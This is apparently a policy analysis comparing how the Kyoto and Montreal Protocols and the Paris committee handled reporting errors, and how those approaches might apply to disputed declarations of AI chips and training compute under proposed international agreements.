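Each theory implies a pattern of reporting errors, though neither side was writing mainly about faulty statistics. If most errors come from confusion and understaffing, they should be most common in small, poor or newly organised offices. They should include both overstatements and understatements, and mostly disappear after an explanation or some training, though they might return when a trained official leaves. If errors come from self-interest, they should usually favour the country that makes them and continue until it stands to lose something. The enforcement view also covers neglect. A government that saves money on statisticians without intending to deceive anyone may keep doing so until it stands to lose more from bad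 figures than it would spend on good ones.

The enforcement view can be written as a simple condition. Suppose a country gains *g* from a false figure if nobody detects it, and loses *L*, compared with reporting honestly, if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, a penalty deters the false figure only when:

p × L > (1 − p) × g

In the earlier landfill example, a country that left out some methane gained a million Kyoto units if reviewers missed it and lost 1.11 million if they adjusted its figure. An adjustment would therefore deter the false figure if the chance of detection was above 47 per cent. But under both treaties, a country could usually correct a figure without a penalty after somebody questioned it. The loss, *L*, was then zero, so the false figure was worth trying at any chance of detection below 100 per cent. The treaties differed more in how they treated a country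 that did not fix the problems in its reporting.

The direction of the errors in Montreal's data doesn't clearly support either theory. Most of the baseline revisions that the committee recommended in 2025 worked in favour of the countries that had asked for them, but Zambia's and Mozambique's first figures wrongly put them over their limits.

### Reports with money or trading rights attached

Under the Montreal Protocol, the threat of losing funding got Mauritania to submit its baseline data within days. That threat did not apply to annual data, which Victor described as "chronically late and incomplete". The comparison is useful because both kinds of data came from the same governments under the same treaty. However, the tasks differ, since consultants can compile a baseline once, while annual data need an office that keeps working after the consultants leave.

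States outside the Montreal Protocol also sent data when trade depended on it, although the treaty did not require them to report. The protocol restricted trade in controlled substances with non-members, but a non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits. By the end of 1995, the Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 non-members and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient for an exemption.

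Kyoto allows a similar comparison between inventories and the periodic reports on climate policy. A country could lose its right to trade if its inventory was late, but not if its policy report was. In 2007, 38 of 41 industrialised countries had complete inventory tables going back to 1990, according to *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*. Only Monaco and Ukraine submitted their tables more than six weeks late, though six countries were that late with the written part of the inventory.

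Governments were much slower with the policy reports due at the start of 2006. That May, South Africa complained on behalf of the developing countries that 15 countries' reports were late. By the autumn of 2007, Canada, Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg had still not sent reports containing the required Kyoto information, according to UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017). Neither Canada nor Ireland had a very late inventory, so they could evidently meet a reporting deadline. However, one office routinely prepares the inventory each year, while a policy report needs contributions from many ministries every few years.

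The enforcement branch made its first ruling in April 2008, so its rulings can't explain the good inventory record of 2007. The prospect of emissions trading may have helped. But in 1996, before Kyoto existed, Victor described reporting under the climate convention as relatively complete and thought that quality and comparability were the bigger problems. Kyoto therefore had little room to improve completeness, and any large effect was probably on quality. *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto* (Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) credits the treaty with establishing international standards for monitoring emissions.

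### How long repairs took and whether they lasted

For the five countries suspended under Kyoto over their national systems, the branch restored eligibility an average of 353 days after the committee received the question. The shortest case took about nine months and the longest about 14. Zambia's case under Montreal also took about 14 months, but Zambia only had to stop double-counting some refrigerants, while the Kyoto countries had to rebuild an office or its methods and then wait for reviewers to check the result.

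Before the Kyoto cases began, four of the five countries had not acted on repeated requests from reviewers. Once a suspension was likely, all four found staff or money, or passed new laws. This is good evidence that advice alone was too weak. It is weaker evidence about whether help would have worked, because the reviewers offered no money or staff with their advice.

Some improvement would probably have happened anyway. Committees take up a country's case when its reporting is unusually bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. Greece was changing contractors when its case began, and its new team's reporting might have improved without a suspension.

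Of the five countries, only Ukraine came before the enforcement branch again, in 2016. It again asked the branch to pass its case to the facilitative branch, and the branch again refused. Ukraine was also the only one of the five outside the European Union, which had established a system for monitoring its members' emissions in 1993. After Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania regained their eligibility, they therefore still had to satisfy the EU, which required much the same figures. Ukraine had no such obligation, and it had also been at war since 2014. A single repeat case is not enough to separate the effect of the war from that of being outside the EU system.

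The case records may not show all of Kyoto's effect. Croatia lost 5.7 million units by accepting corrections while its review was still under way. Other countries probably fixed faults early to avoid a hearing, but cases avoided this way can't be counted.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

Kyoto's enforcement branch mostly suspended formerly communist countries, several of which had large surpluses of units to sell. These were the countries most likely to respond to a trading ban. It never suspended a large Western economy, so its record doesn't show how one would have reacted.

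The Montreal Protocol funded much of the work of reporting, so its record shows the combined effect of questioning countries about their reports and giving them money. Penalties were also available, including trade restrictions on non-members and the possible loss of funding. Montreal's record is therefore only a partial test of the managerial view.

Victor gave the Multilateral Fund more credit than the Implementation Committee for results in developing countries. He could see the committee's direct influence only where countries found it relatively easy to comply, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected. But his study ended in 1995, before the committee had much experience with breaches of the limits themselves.

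The biggest gap in the evidence is that no one seems to have measured how accurate a country's figures were before and after its case under either treaty. Researchers can count late reports and blank cells, but a government can report on time and in full and still be wrong, as China was about CFC-11.

### Canada leaves and Kyoto runs out of penalties

All countries with targets complied with Kyoto in the end, but many had not needed to do much. I4CE (2014), a French research institute, attributes most of the overachievement in the first period to "hot air", meaning reductions that the formerly communist countries had made before 1997, which amounted to 18.5 per cent of all base-year emissions. The other countries would have complied as a group even without this hot air. Morel and colleagues found Kyoto's direct effect on domestic emissions unclear and thought domestic policies, especially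 the EU's emissions trading scheme, had done more to reduce them. Kyoto's perfect compliance record is therefore consistent with the view that its commitments were shallow for most of the countries that stayed.

The commitment was not shallow for Canada, which said openly that it would miss its target. The facilitative branch discussed Canada's figures in October 2011 and at some point offered it advice. In December 2011, Canada gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Protocol, which took effect a year later. The enforcement branch could not rule on any country's target until reviewers had checked the final inventories for the period, which they expected to finish in 2014, about two years after Canada had left.

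A penalty for bad reporting was not the reason Canada left Kyoto. Canada had fixed its missing registry in 2008 while its case was open, which is a small success for the enforcement approach. It also continued to send yearly inventories under the climate convention, which had no enforcement branch. Its departure shows that a treaty can't impose a penalty larger than what a government expects to lose by leaving, because the government can withdraw instead. Kyoto required only a year's notice.

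A country could easily avoid Kyoto's penalty for excess emissions, even without leaving the Protocol. The penalty was a deduction from the country's target for the next period, so the country could refuse a new target or negotiate one loose enough to absorb the deduction. Suspension from trading applied immediately, but it had no effect after trading ended in September 2023.

The Compliance Committee ran out of regular work in September 2025, its twentieth year of operation. The enforcement branch closed its last case, Liechtenstein's, and the facilitative branch finished its last analyses. The full committee then decided it did not need to schedule more meetings, according to UN Climate Change, though its bureau can still call one if necessary. The committee asked governments to consider its future, and in November they postponed the question until their November 2026 session (UNFCCC, 2025).

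### Offers of help that nobody took up

Countries made almost no use of Kyoto's facilitative branch, which offered advice. Between 2006 and mid-2017, no country asked the Compliance Committee for help with its own case. No question from reviewers reached the facilitative branch, and the enforcement branch never referred one to it, according to the UNFCCC. If most governments with reporting problems simply lacked capacity, they should have welcomed the branch's advice.

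South Africa's complaint about the 15 late policy reports was the only case one party brought against others. The facilitative branch dropped the complaint against Latvia and Slovenia, which had since reported. For the other 13 countries, it could not reach a three-quarters majority either to proceed or to stop. Some members doubted that South Africa's complaint counted as one by a party, because it was made on behalf of a group of countries. The committee later asked the Kyoto parties, in 2007 and 2009, what it could do about late policy reports. The parties urged the countries concerned to report but did not say what the committee could do.

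The facilitative branch could also warn countries that they might miss their emissions targets. It examined Italy, Austria and Croatia in 2012 and 2013 but thought it had too little information to act. In September 2014, almost two years after the first commitment period ended, it noted that all three were on track.

The lack of money probably explains much of this. Russia and four other formerly communist countries did report themselves to Montreal's committee in 1995. According to Victor, the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, would pay for costly projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine only if the committee approved their plans. Asking for help therefore brought them closer to a grant. A country that approached Kyoto's facilitative branch could expect advice and perhaps unwelcome publicity.

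Montreal's help and reminders have also had limits. They have brought in every party's data for the years up to 2023, but often late. The average number of parties missing the deadline rose from 20 a year for 2015–2019 data to 25 a year for 2020–2024 data. The total still missing when the Meeting of the Parties named the late countries rose from six for the first five years to 18 for the second five. The pandemic, the additional data on HFCs and an earlier cut-off for the 2024 data may explain part of the rise. But a late country faces little consequence beyond being named in a decision, and some seem to have got used to it.

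Some governments wanted a mild procedure because they were unsure whether they could meet Montreal's strict limits and didn't want a stronger one that might be used against them. The United States became less enthusiastic about a stronger procedure from 1990, partly because it did not want a finding that it had failed to pay its share of the Multilateral Fund. Victor thought other treaties need not have such a mild procedure, and that strong commitments often need strong controls.

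### The Paris committee, which cannot penalise anyone

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a compliance committee that works in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". The agreement has neither suspensions like Kyoto's nor its own fund like Montreal's. Countries must submit a new climate plan every five years and a progress report, including an emissions inventory, every two years. The least developed countries and small island states may choose when to send the progress report.

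The first progress reports were due on 31 December 2024 and the new plans on 10 February 2025. The table shows how many countries had not submitted them, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

| End of committee meeting | No new plan | Mandatory report missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
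| April 2025 | 171 of 195 | 37 of 120 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 of 194 | 14 of 119 |

The US climate policy group C2ES misread the first row when it stated in *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026) that 208 parties failed to meet their obligations in 2025. The Paris Agreement had only 195 parties. The figure is the sum of 171 missing plans and 37 missing reports, which UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) correctly describes as 208 cases. At least 13 parties must have been on both lists.

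C2ES also credits the committee with helping countries submit 106 plans. The committee itself counted 126 plans submitted between April 2025 and July 2026, but it's unclear how many countries submitted theirs because of its letters. The largest group, 75 plans, arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. Governments held their annual climate conference in Belém, Brazil, during those months, and many probably wanted a plan ready for it.

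Countries gave the committee many reasons for their delays, including late funding, missing data, slow approval procedures, changes of government and war. But a lack of capacity can't explain every delay. Only 24 countries had submitted a new plan by the end of the April 2025 meeting, so at least 13 of the 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries with Kyoto targets had missed the date too. Ambiguity may have contributed, as the Chayeses would have predicted. Committee members disagreed about what counted as a "successive" plan, and some wanted a clearer deadline for the next round.

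The Paris progress reports are a better comparison with Kyoto and Montreal than the national plans are, because a plan is a political promise that a cabinet may argue over for months. The committee's figures imply that 72 of the 120 countries required to report on time, or 60 per cent, did so. About 18 months after the deadline, 88 per cent had sent everything required. Under Montreal, 86 per cent of parties met the deadline for their 2024 data, and all but one had reported within a year. Montreal's data are much simpler and its parties have had decades of practice, whereas this was the first round of Paris reports. Montreal's funding and its practice of naming late countries could still explain part of the gap.

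The Paris committee has been reluctant to name countries that don't respond to it. In October 2025, it noted that more than 45 countries had sent it no information about their cases. By July 2026, 12 had still not answered any of its messages. Members disagreed about whether to publish the names of these countries, so they invited the 12 to a consultation in September and agreed to revisit the question then.

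These figures show only whether documents arrived. The committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report, but only with the consent of the country concerned. In July 2026, after reviewers had carried out 84 reviews, its members were still discussing how to recognise such inconsistencies. The second round of progress reports, due on 31 December 2026, will show whether the countries that needed reminders the first time have become more punctual.

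## How each approach would treat an error in reported AI compute

No international agreement appears to require compute declarations yet. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump did not want to go further. In November, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained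 how this would work. Published accounts of these agreements don't mention declaring chips or data centres, so such declarations exist only in researchers' proposals.

### What states would declare

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

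Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

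States would also have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it started, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. In a training run, a developer uses chips to create or improve an AI model, and the draft measures the run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each reported run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

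Most other proposals include some of these measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. Seven have a register of chip locations, six track chip production, and five require reports on how chips are used. Four ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The proposals contain much less on what should happen when a declaration looks wrong. Under the MIRI draft, a state with doubts notifies the state in question, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the case goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can call a challenge inspection, and the state must then let inspectors into the suspected site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make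 the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states act to stop the dangerous work.

These rules leave several gaps. The draft sets no margin of error for the register and no provisional figure for others to use during a dispute. A state could presumably correct a mistake in its next 90-day update, but no rule settles whether a correction closes the case. The council could choose among several consequences, but the options are the same for a state that miscounted its chips as for one that hid them. The council also needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

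Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison omits responses to violations and disputes between states. Kyoto and Montreal both had detailed procedures for these, which may be useful to anyone who tries to fill the gaps.

### How honest errors arise

A state with several types of chip has to convert them to a common unit, and it can make mistakes in the conversion. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that each perform 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so the state has about 51,000 H100-equivalents. But manufacturers often advertise a second speed, up to twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. An official who used that speed by mistake could declare as many as 101,000.

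A subtler problem is that Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent in two ways. One uses a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. The other multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Both give the same result for an H100, but chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and a chip designed for 8-bit numbers might perform 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,600 trillion 8-bit ones. It would count as 0.40 H100-equivalents under the first definition and 0.81 under the second. A state with 100,000 of these chips could declare 40,000 or 81,000 H100-equivalents and defend either figure. Like the dispute over Croatia's baseline, this one would be about a rule, so recounting the chips would not settle it.

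The same confusion can affect reports of training runs. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. An official who treats two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation would report 0.75 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit. The draft counts the higher of the two totals, which is over the limit, so the run would be illegal.

Officials can also be wrong about which chips to include:

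- A data centre has 50,000 chips but only enough electricity to run 40,000. The operator reports 40,000 because that is the capacity it can sell, but the register should include all 50,000.
- A company from one state rents 20,000 chips in another. If both governments declare them, the world total is 20,000 too high. If each leaves them to the other, it is 20,000 too low.
- A shipment of 5,000 chips leaves one state on 30 March and arrives in another on 4 April. If both registers show the position on 31 March, neither includes it.
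- An operator removes 2,000 broken chips from its records. Under the MIRI draft, they still count as working chips until officials certify that somebody has destroyed them.
- A company has 45,000 chips but tells its government that it has 30,000, because it bought the rest from smugglers. The government then submits a false figure in good faith.

Small clusters that must be registered are easy to overlook because the draft sets a limit on memory as well as speed. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips are about as fast as ten H100s, well below the speed limit of 16 H100s. But together they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory, above the limit of 1,280, so a laboratory with ten of them would have to be on the register.

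Nobody knows how large such errors would be, since no state has made these declarations. Experience under the Montreal Protocol suggests that the first declarations could be far off. Nigeria, for example, roughly doubled its average HFC figure when it reviewed its records.

### How outsiders could check a declaration

The simplest check is to count the chips at each declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that international inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, this needs no new technology and could begin almost immediately. These inspections could make the figures for declared sites nearly exact, but they would not reveal a site that a state had not declared.

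Inspectors could look for missing chips by comparing the register with production and sales records. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Even so, public records leave a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think that further work could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

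Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state deliberately hides.

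Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's capacity, but the estimate depends on the type of chip. A site that uses 100 megawatts could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 if its chips do 50 per cent more work per watt. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, so observers could mistake one for a data centre.

Chips could also help prove their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the result, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a determined government.

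Checking training runs requires different evidence. Operators could record what each chip did, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the records account for nearly all the hours the chips were running, too few hours remain for a large secret run. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses several kinds of verification and concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries still requires research and testing.

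### An invented case: 80,000 missing chip equivalents

In a hypothetical case, a state declares AI chips equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s. Observers use trade records and electricity data to estimate the total at 1,080,000, or 8 per cent higher. The agreement does not limit how many chips a state may have, but it requires a complete declaration. Members may import AI chips as long as they follow the rules.

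The observers may be wrong. If their estimate could be off by 15 per cent in either direction, the true total is anywhere from 918,000 to 1,242,000, and the declaration could be correct. But suppose that the 80,000 are real and that there are three possible causes:

- **Conversion error.** The state has 200,000 chips worth 1.4 H100-equivalents each, but an official counted them as 1 each.
- **Leased site.** A foreign company rents a data centre in the state with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Officials thought that the company's own government would declare it.
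- **Concealed site.** The government has put 80,000 H100-equivalents in a military facility and deliberately left them out.

The table applies each treaty's procedure and deadlines unchanged, except that suspension means losing the right to import AI chips. The Kyoto rows use the latest date for each step, and the Montreal rows use the timing of Zambia's case.

| Procedure and cause | Question | Presumption | Correction | Consequence | Time since declaration |
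|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto: conversion error | How did you convert each chip type? | Missing evidence counts against the state | State declares 1,080,000 | None | 7 months |
| Kyoto: leased site, if the state denies it must declare it | Why is this site missing? | Same | Reviewers raise the total to 1,084,800 | Finding of non-compliance, suspension and a plan | Up to 14 months, plus the suspension |
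| Kyoto: concealed site | Where are the other chips? | Same | Reviewers raise the total to 1,084,800, if they can use the observers' estimate | Same as for the leased site | Up to 14 months, plus the suspension |
| Montreal: conversion error | Can you explain the difference? | The state's own figure stands | State declares 1,080,000 | None | About 5 months |
| Montreal: leased site | Same, then which state should declare it? | Same | State adds the site, with help if needed | Perhaps a decision naming the state, and a plan | About 14 months |
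| Montreal: concealed site | Same | Same | None, because the state repeats its figure | Probably a request for more information | No fixed end |

The figure of 1,084,800 comes from Kyoto's method for adjustments. Reviewers would estimate the missing site at 80,000 and, if the uncertainty was between 10 and 30 per cent, multiply that by 1.06. The result, 84,800, is about 8.5 per cent of the declared total, which is above Kyoto's limit of 7 per cent, so the state would lose its import rights.

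Both procedures handle the conversion error well. If the register lists the type and number of chips, the secretariat could find the mistake without asking. It could also do the conversion itself, as the Ozone Secretariat does for chemicals.

The leased site causes more trouble. If the state agrees to declare it when reviewers ask, Kyoto's procedure ends after seven months without a penalty. If the state sincerely thinks the other government is responsible for declaring the site, it could be suspended until it gives up its legal argument, as Croatia was. Montreal's procedure gives the two governments time to agree, but the official total could be 80,000 too low for over a year.

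Neither procedure handles the concealed site well. A government that hides a building can also leave it out of the documents that Kyoto-style reviewers would check. If reviewers did rely on the observers' estimate, the state would get the same suspension as a state with an honest dispute over a lease, and it could end the suspension by declaring the site. Under a Montreal-style procedure, the state could repeat its figure and might never face a formal case, just as China never faced one over CFC-11.

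The delays also matter much more for AI. Kyoto's procedure could take 434 days to produce a ruling. Chips equivalent to 80,000 H100s, running at half their maximum 16-bit speed, perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in 293 days.

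Even the MIRI draft's timetable would be too slow to prevent an illegal run. It allows a government five days to explain itself and one day to open the site, and in that time the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. Yet five days may be too short for an honest government to find its mistake, since Zambia needed eight months to explain its double counting.

### Arguments for a finding, a question, or both

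The case for an early finding is that other states act on the declared figure. If they are holding back their own AI development because they believe a rival is doing the same, an understated total from that rival could put them at a disadvantage. A provisional figure that errs against the rival would protect them during the dispute and encourage the rival to produce its evidence.

However, the provisional figure would be only as accurate as the estimate behind it. A 15 per cent error in the observers' estimate would be nearly twice the gap in the invented case. The estimate might also come from a rival's intelligence agency, which may not want to reveal its sources and, unlike Kyoto's reviewers, could have reasons to exaggerate.

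As under Kyoto, a finding of non-compliance would not require proof of intent, which saves time. But other states in an AI agreement would want to know whether an error was deliberate, because a state that hid a site may have hidden others, while one that used the wrong conversion factor poses no new danger. They could not learn this from the finding alone.

People who hold the managerial view would first ask the government about the error. Many early errors would probably be honest, because the definitions would be new, the reporting offices inexperienced and most of the chips privately owned. A government that expects a penalty may also keep quiet when it finds its own mistake, as North Korea could have done over its HCFC figures.

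Supporters of the enforcement view could reply that the United States and China have enough money and expertise to count their chips. Help would be more useful to smaller countries where foreign companies build data centres. Asking a question first also warns a government that has something to hide, though this may not matter much if inspectors can arrive quickly. Chips equivalent to 80,000 H100s could fill 10,000 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to remove in a day. The MIRI draft also allows other states to watch the site and check vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. But a letter with a three-month deadline would give the government plenty of time to move the chips.

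The two approaches could also be used one after the other. The secretariat would ask for an explanation, inspectors would check it, and a finding would follow only if the state refused to cooperate. Nobody would have to guess at the start whether the error was deliberate. A state that had overlooked a leased site could hand over the lease and the serial numbers and let inspectors in. A state hiding a military site would have to refuse, lie or admit it.

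The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols both combined questions and penalties to some extent, so the disagreement is over how long the questioning should last and who decides that it has failed.

One objection to a sequence is that a government could hide a site until somebody asked, and then call the omission an oversight. If a prompt correction carried no penalty, the government would lose little by trying. Inspectors could reduce this incentive by asking for records of everything the site's chips had done since they arrived. If the records were missing or showed an illegal training run, the government could face a penalty even though it had declared the site. This approach requires records that are hard to fake, and the technology for checking them is not ready.

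Another objection is that two stages take longer than one. A Montreal-style inquiry as long as Zambia's, followed by Kyoto's expedited procedure, would take about 17 months, so combining them would require much shorter deadlines than either treaty had. It might help to vary the deadline by problem. For example, a state could have weeks to explain a conversion factor but only a day or two to open a suspected site.

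### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips resemble Montreal's chemicals more than Kyoto's emissions. They are manufactured goods that come from a small number of factories and cross borders, so importers and exporters can compare their records. In other ways, compute is different from both:

| | Emissions | Ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials report | Mostly estimates, from data such as fuel sales | Tonnes made, imported and exported | Individual chips, sites and training runs |
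| Secrecy | Mainly commercial | Mainly commercial | Commercial and military |
| Outside evidence | Mostly official statistics | Trade partners' reports and air samples | Sales records, satellites, electricity use and inspections |
| How soon an omission can matter | Over years or decades | Over years or decades | Within days or months |
| What a state could lose | Right to trade units | Funding and trade in the chemicals | Access to chips or shared AI services |

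Kyoto's enforcement branch could rule against Greece or Bulgaria because most of the branch's members had little at stake. An agreement centred on the United States and China would have no neutral majority. Neither country would lose a case if both had a veto, but they might not join without one. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto made little difference to other countries' security, but if the United States or China left a compute agreement, the other would probably stop following it too.

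The rivalry would also affect how countries interpret routine questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that US–Chinese talks on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. A letter asking about 80,000 missing chips could look like an attempt to find out where a military keeps its computers.

A foreign expert's knowledge of a country's landfill methane emissions would not weaken its army, but an enemy could use a register of AI chips to choose which buildings to attack. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other states could more easily disable chips in declared facilities if a government broke the agreement. A state could therefore have a defensive reason to omit a site even if it was not training anything illegal there.

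The draft allows sensitive sites to limit foreign inspectors' access and use more automatic monitoring. This might make the agreement acceptable to armed forces, but the sites with the weakest inspections would also be the most attractive places to cheat. Kyoto's reviewers faced a much easier version of this problem, one that a promise of confidentiality could solve.

If a state exceeded a limit on computing time, a deduction like Kyoto's would do little to repair the harm. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit could in principle make up for the extra tonnes in the next period. But taking computing time away from a state next year would not undo a model it had trained this year. By then, the state could have copied the model to other computers and used it to help develop a better one.

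Compute has no equivalent of Kyoto's market in emission units, but a state could be suspended from buying chips instead. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and replaces a quarter of them every year. A suspension of eight months, about the average under Kyoto, would delay the replacement of roughly 167,000, twice the number in the concealed site. The threat could therefore have some effect on a state that imports all its chips.

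A threat to cut off access to chips would have less effect on China, because such a threat works only if the country has access to lose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported by AsiaOne that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under US licences in November 2026, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own. That same week, the US government tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. For the threat to work, the United States would first have to offer China more chips in return for accurate declarations, which is the opposite of its current policy.

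Suspending the United States would be harder still. It depends on chip factories in Taiwan and on machines from the Dutch company ASML, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments would be unlikely to cut off an ally over a disputed register. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, which creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Such a group could more easily restrict sales to outsiders than to its leading member.

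Shared benefits could work better for countries that are not leaders in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and an AI agreement could offer computing time, approved models or help building data centres. The MIRI draft would let members buy and use chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be illegal, much like Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-members. A small country might well declare a leased data centre to keep these benefits. The United States and China already have their own models and data centres, so neither would lose much if the other stopped sharing.
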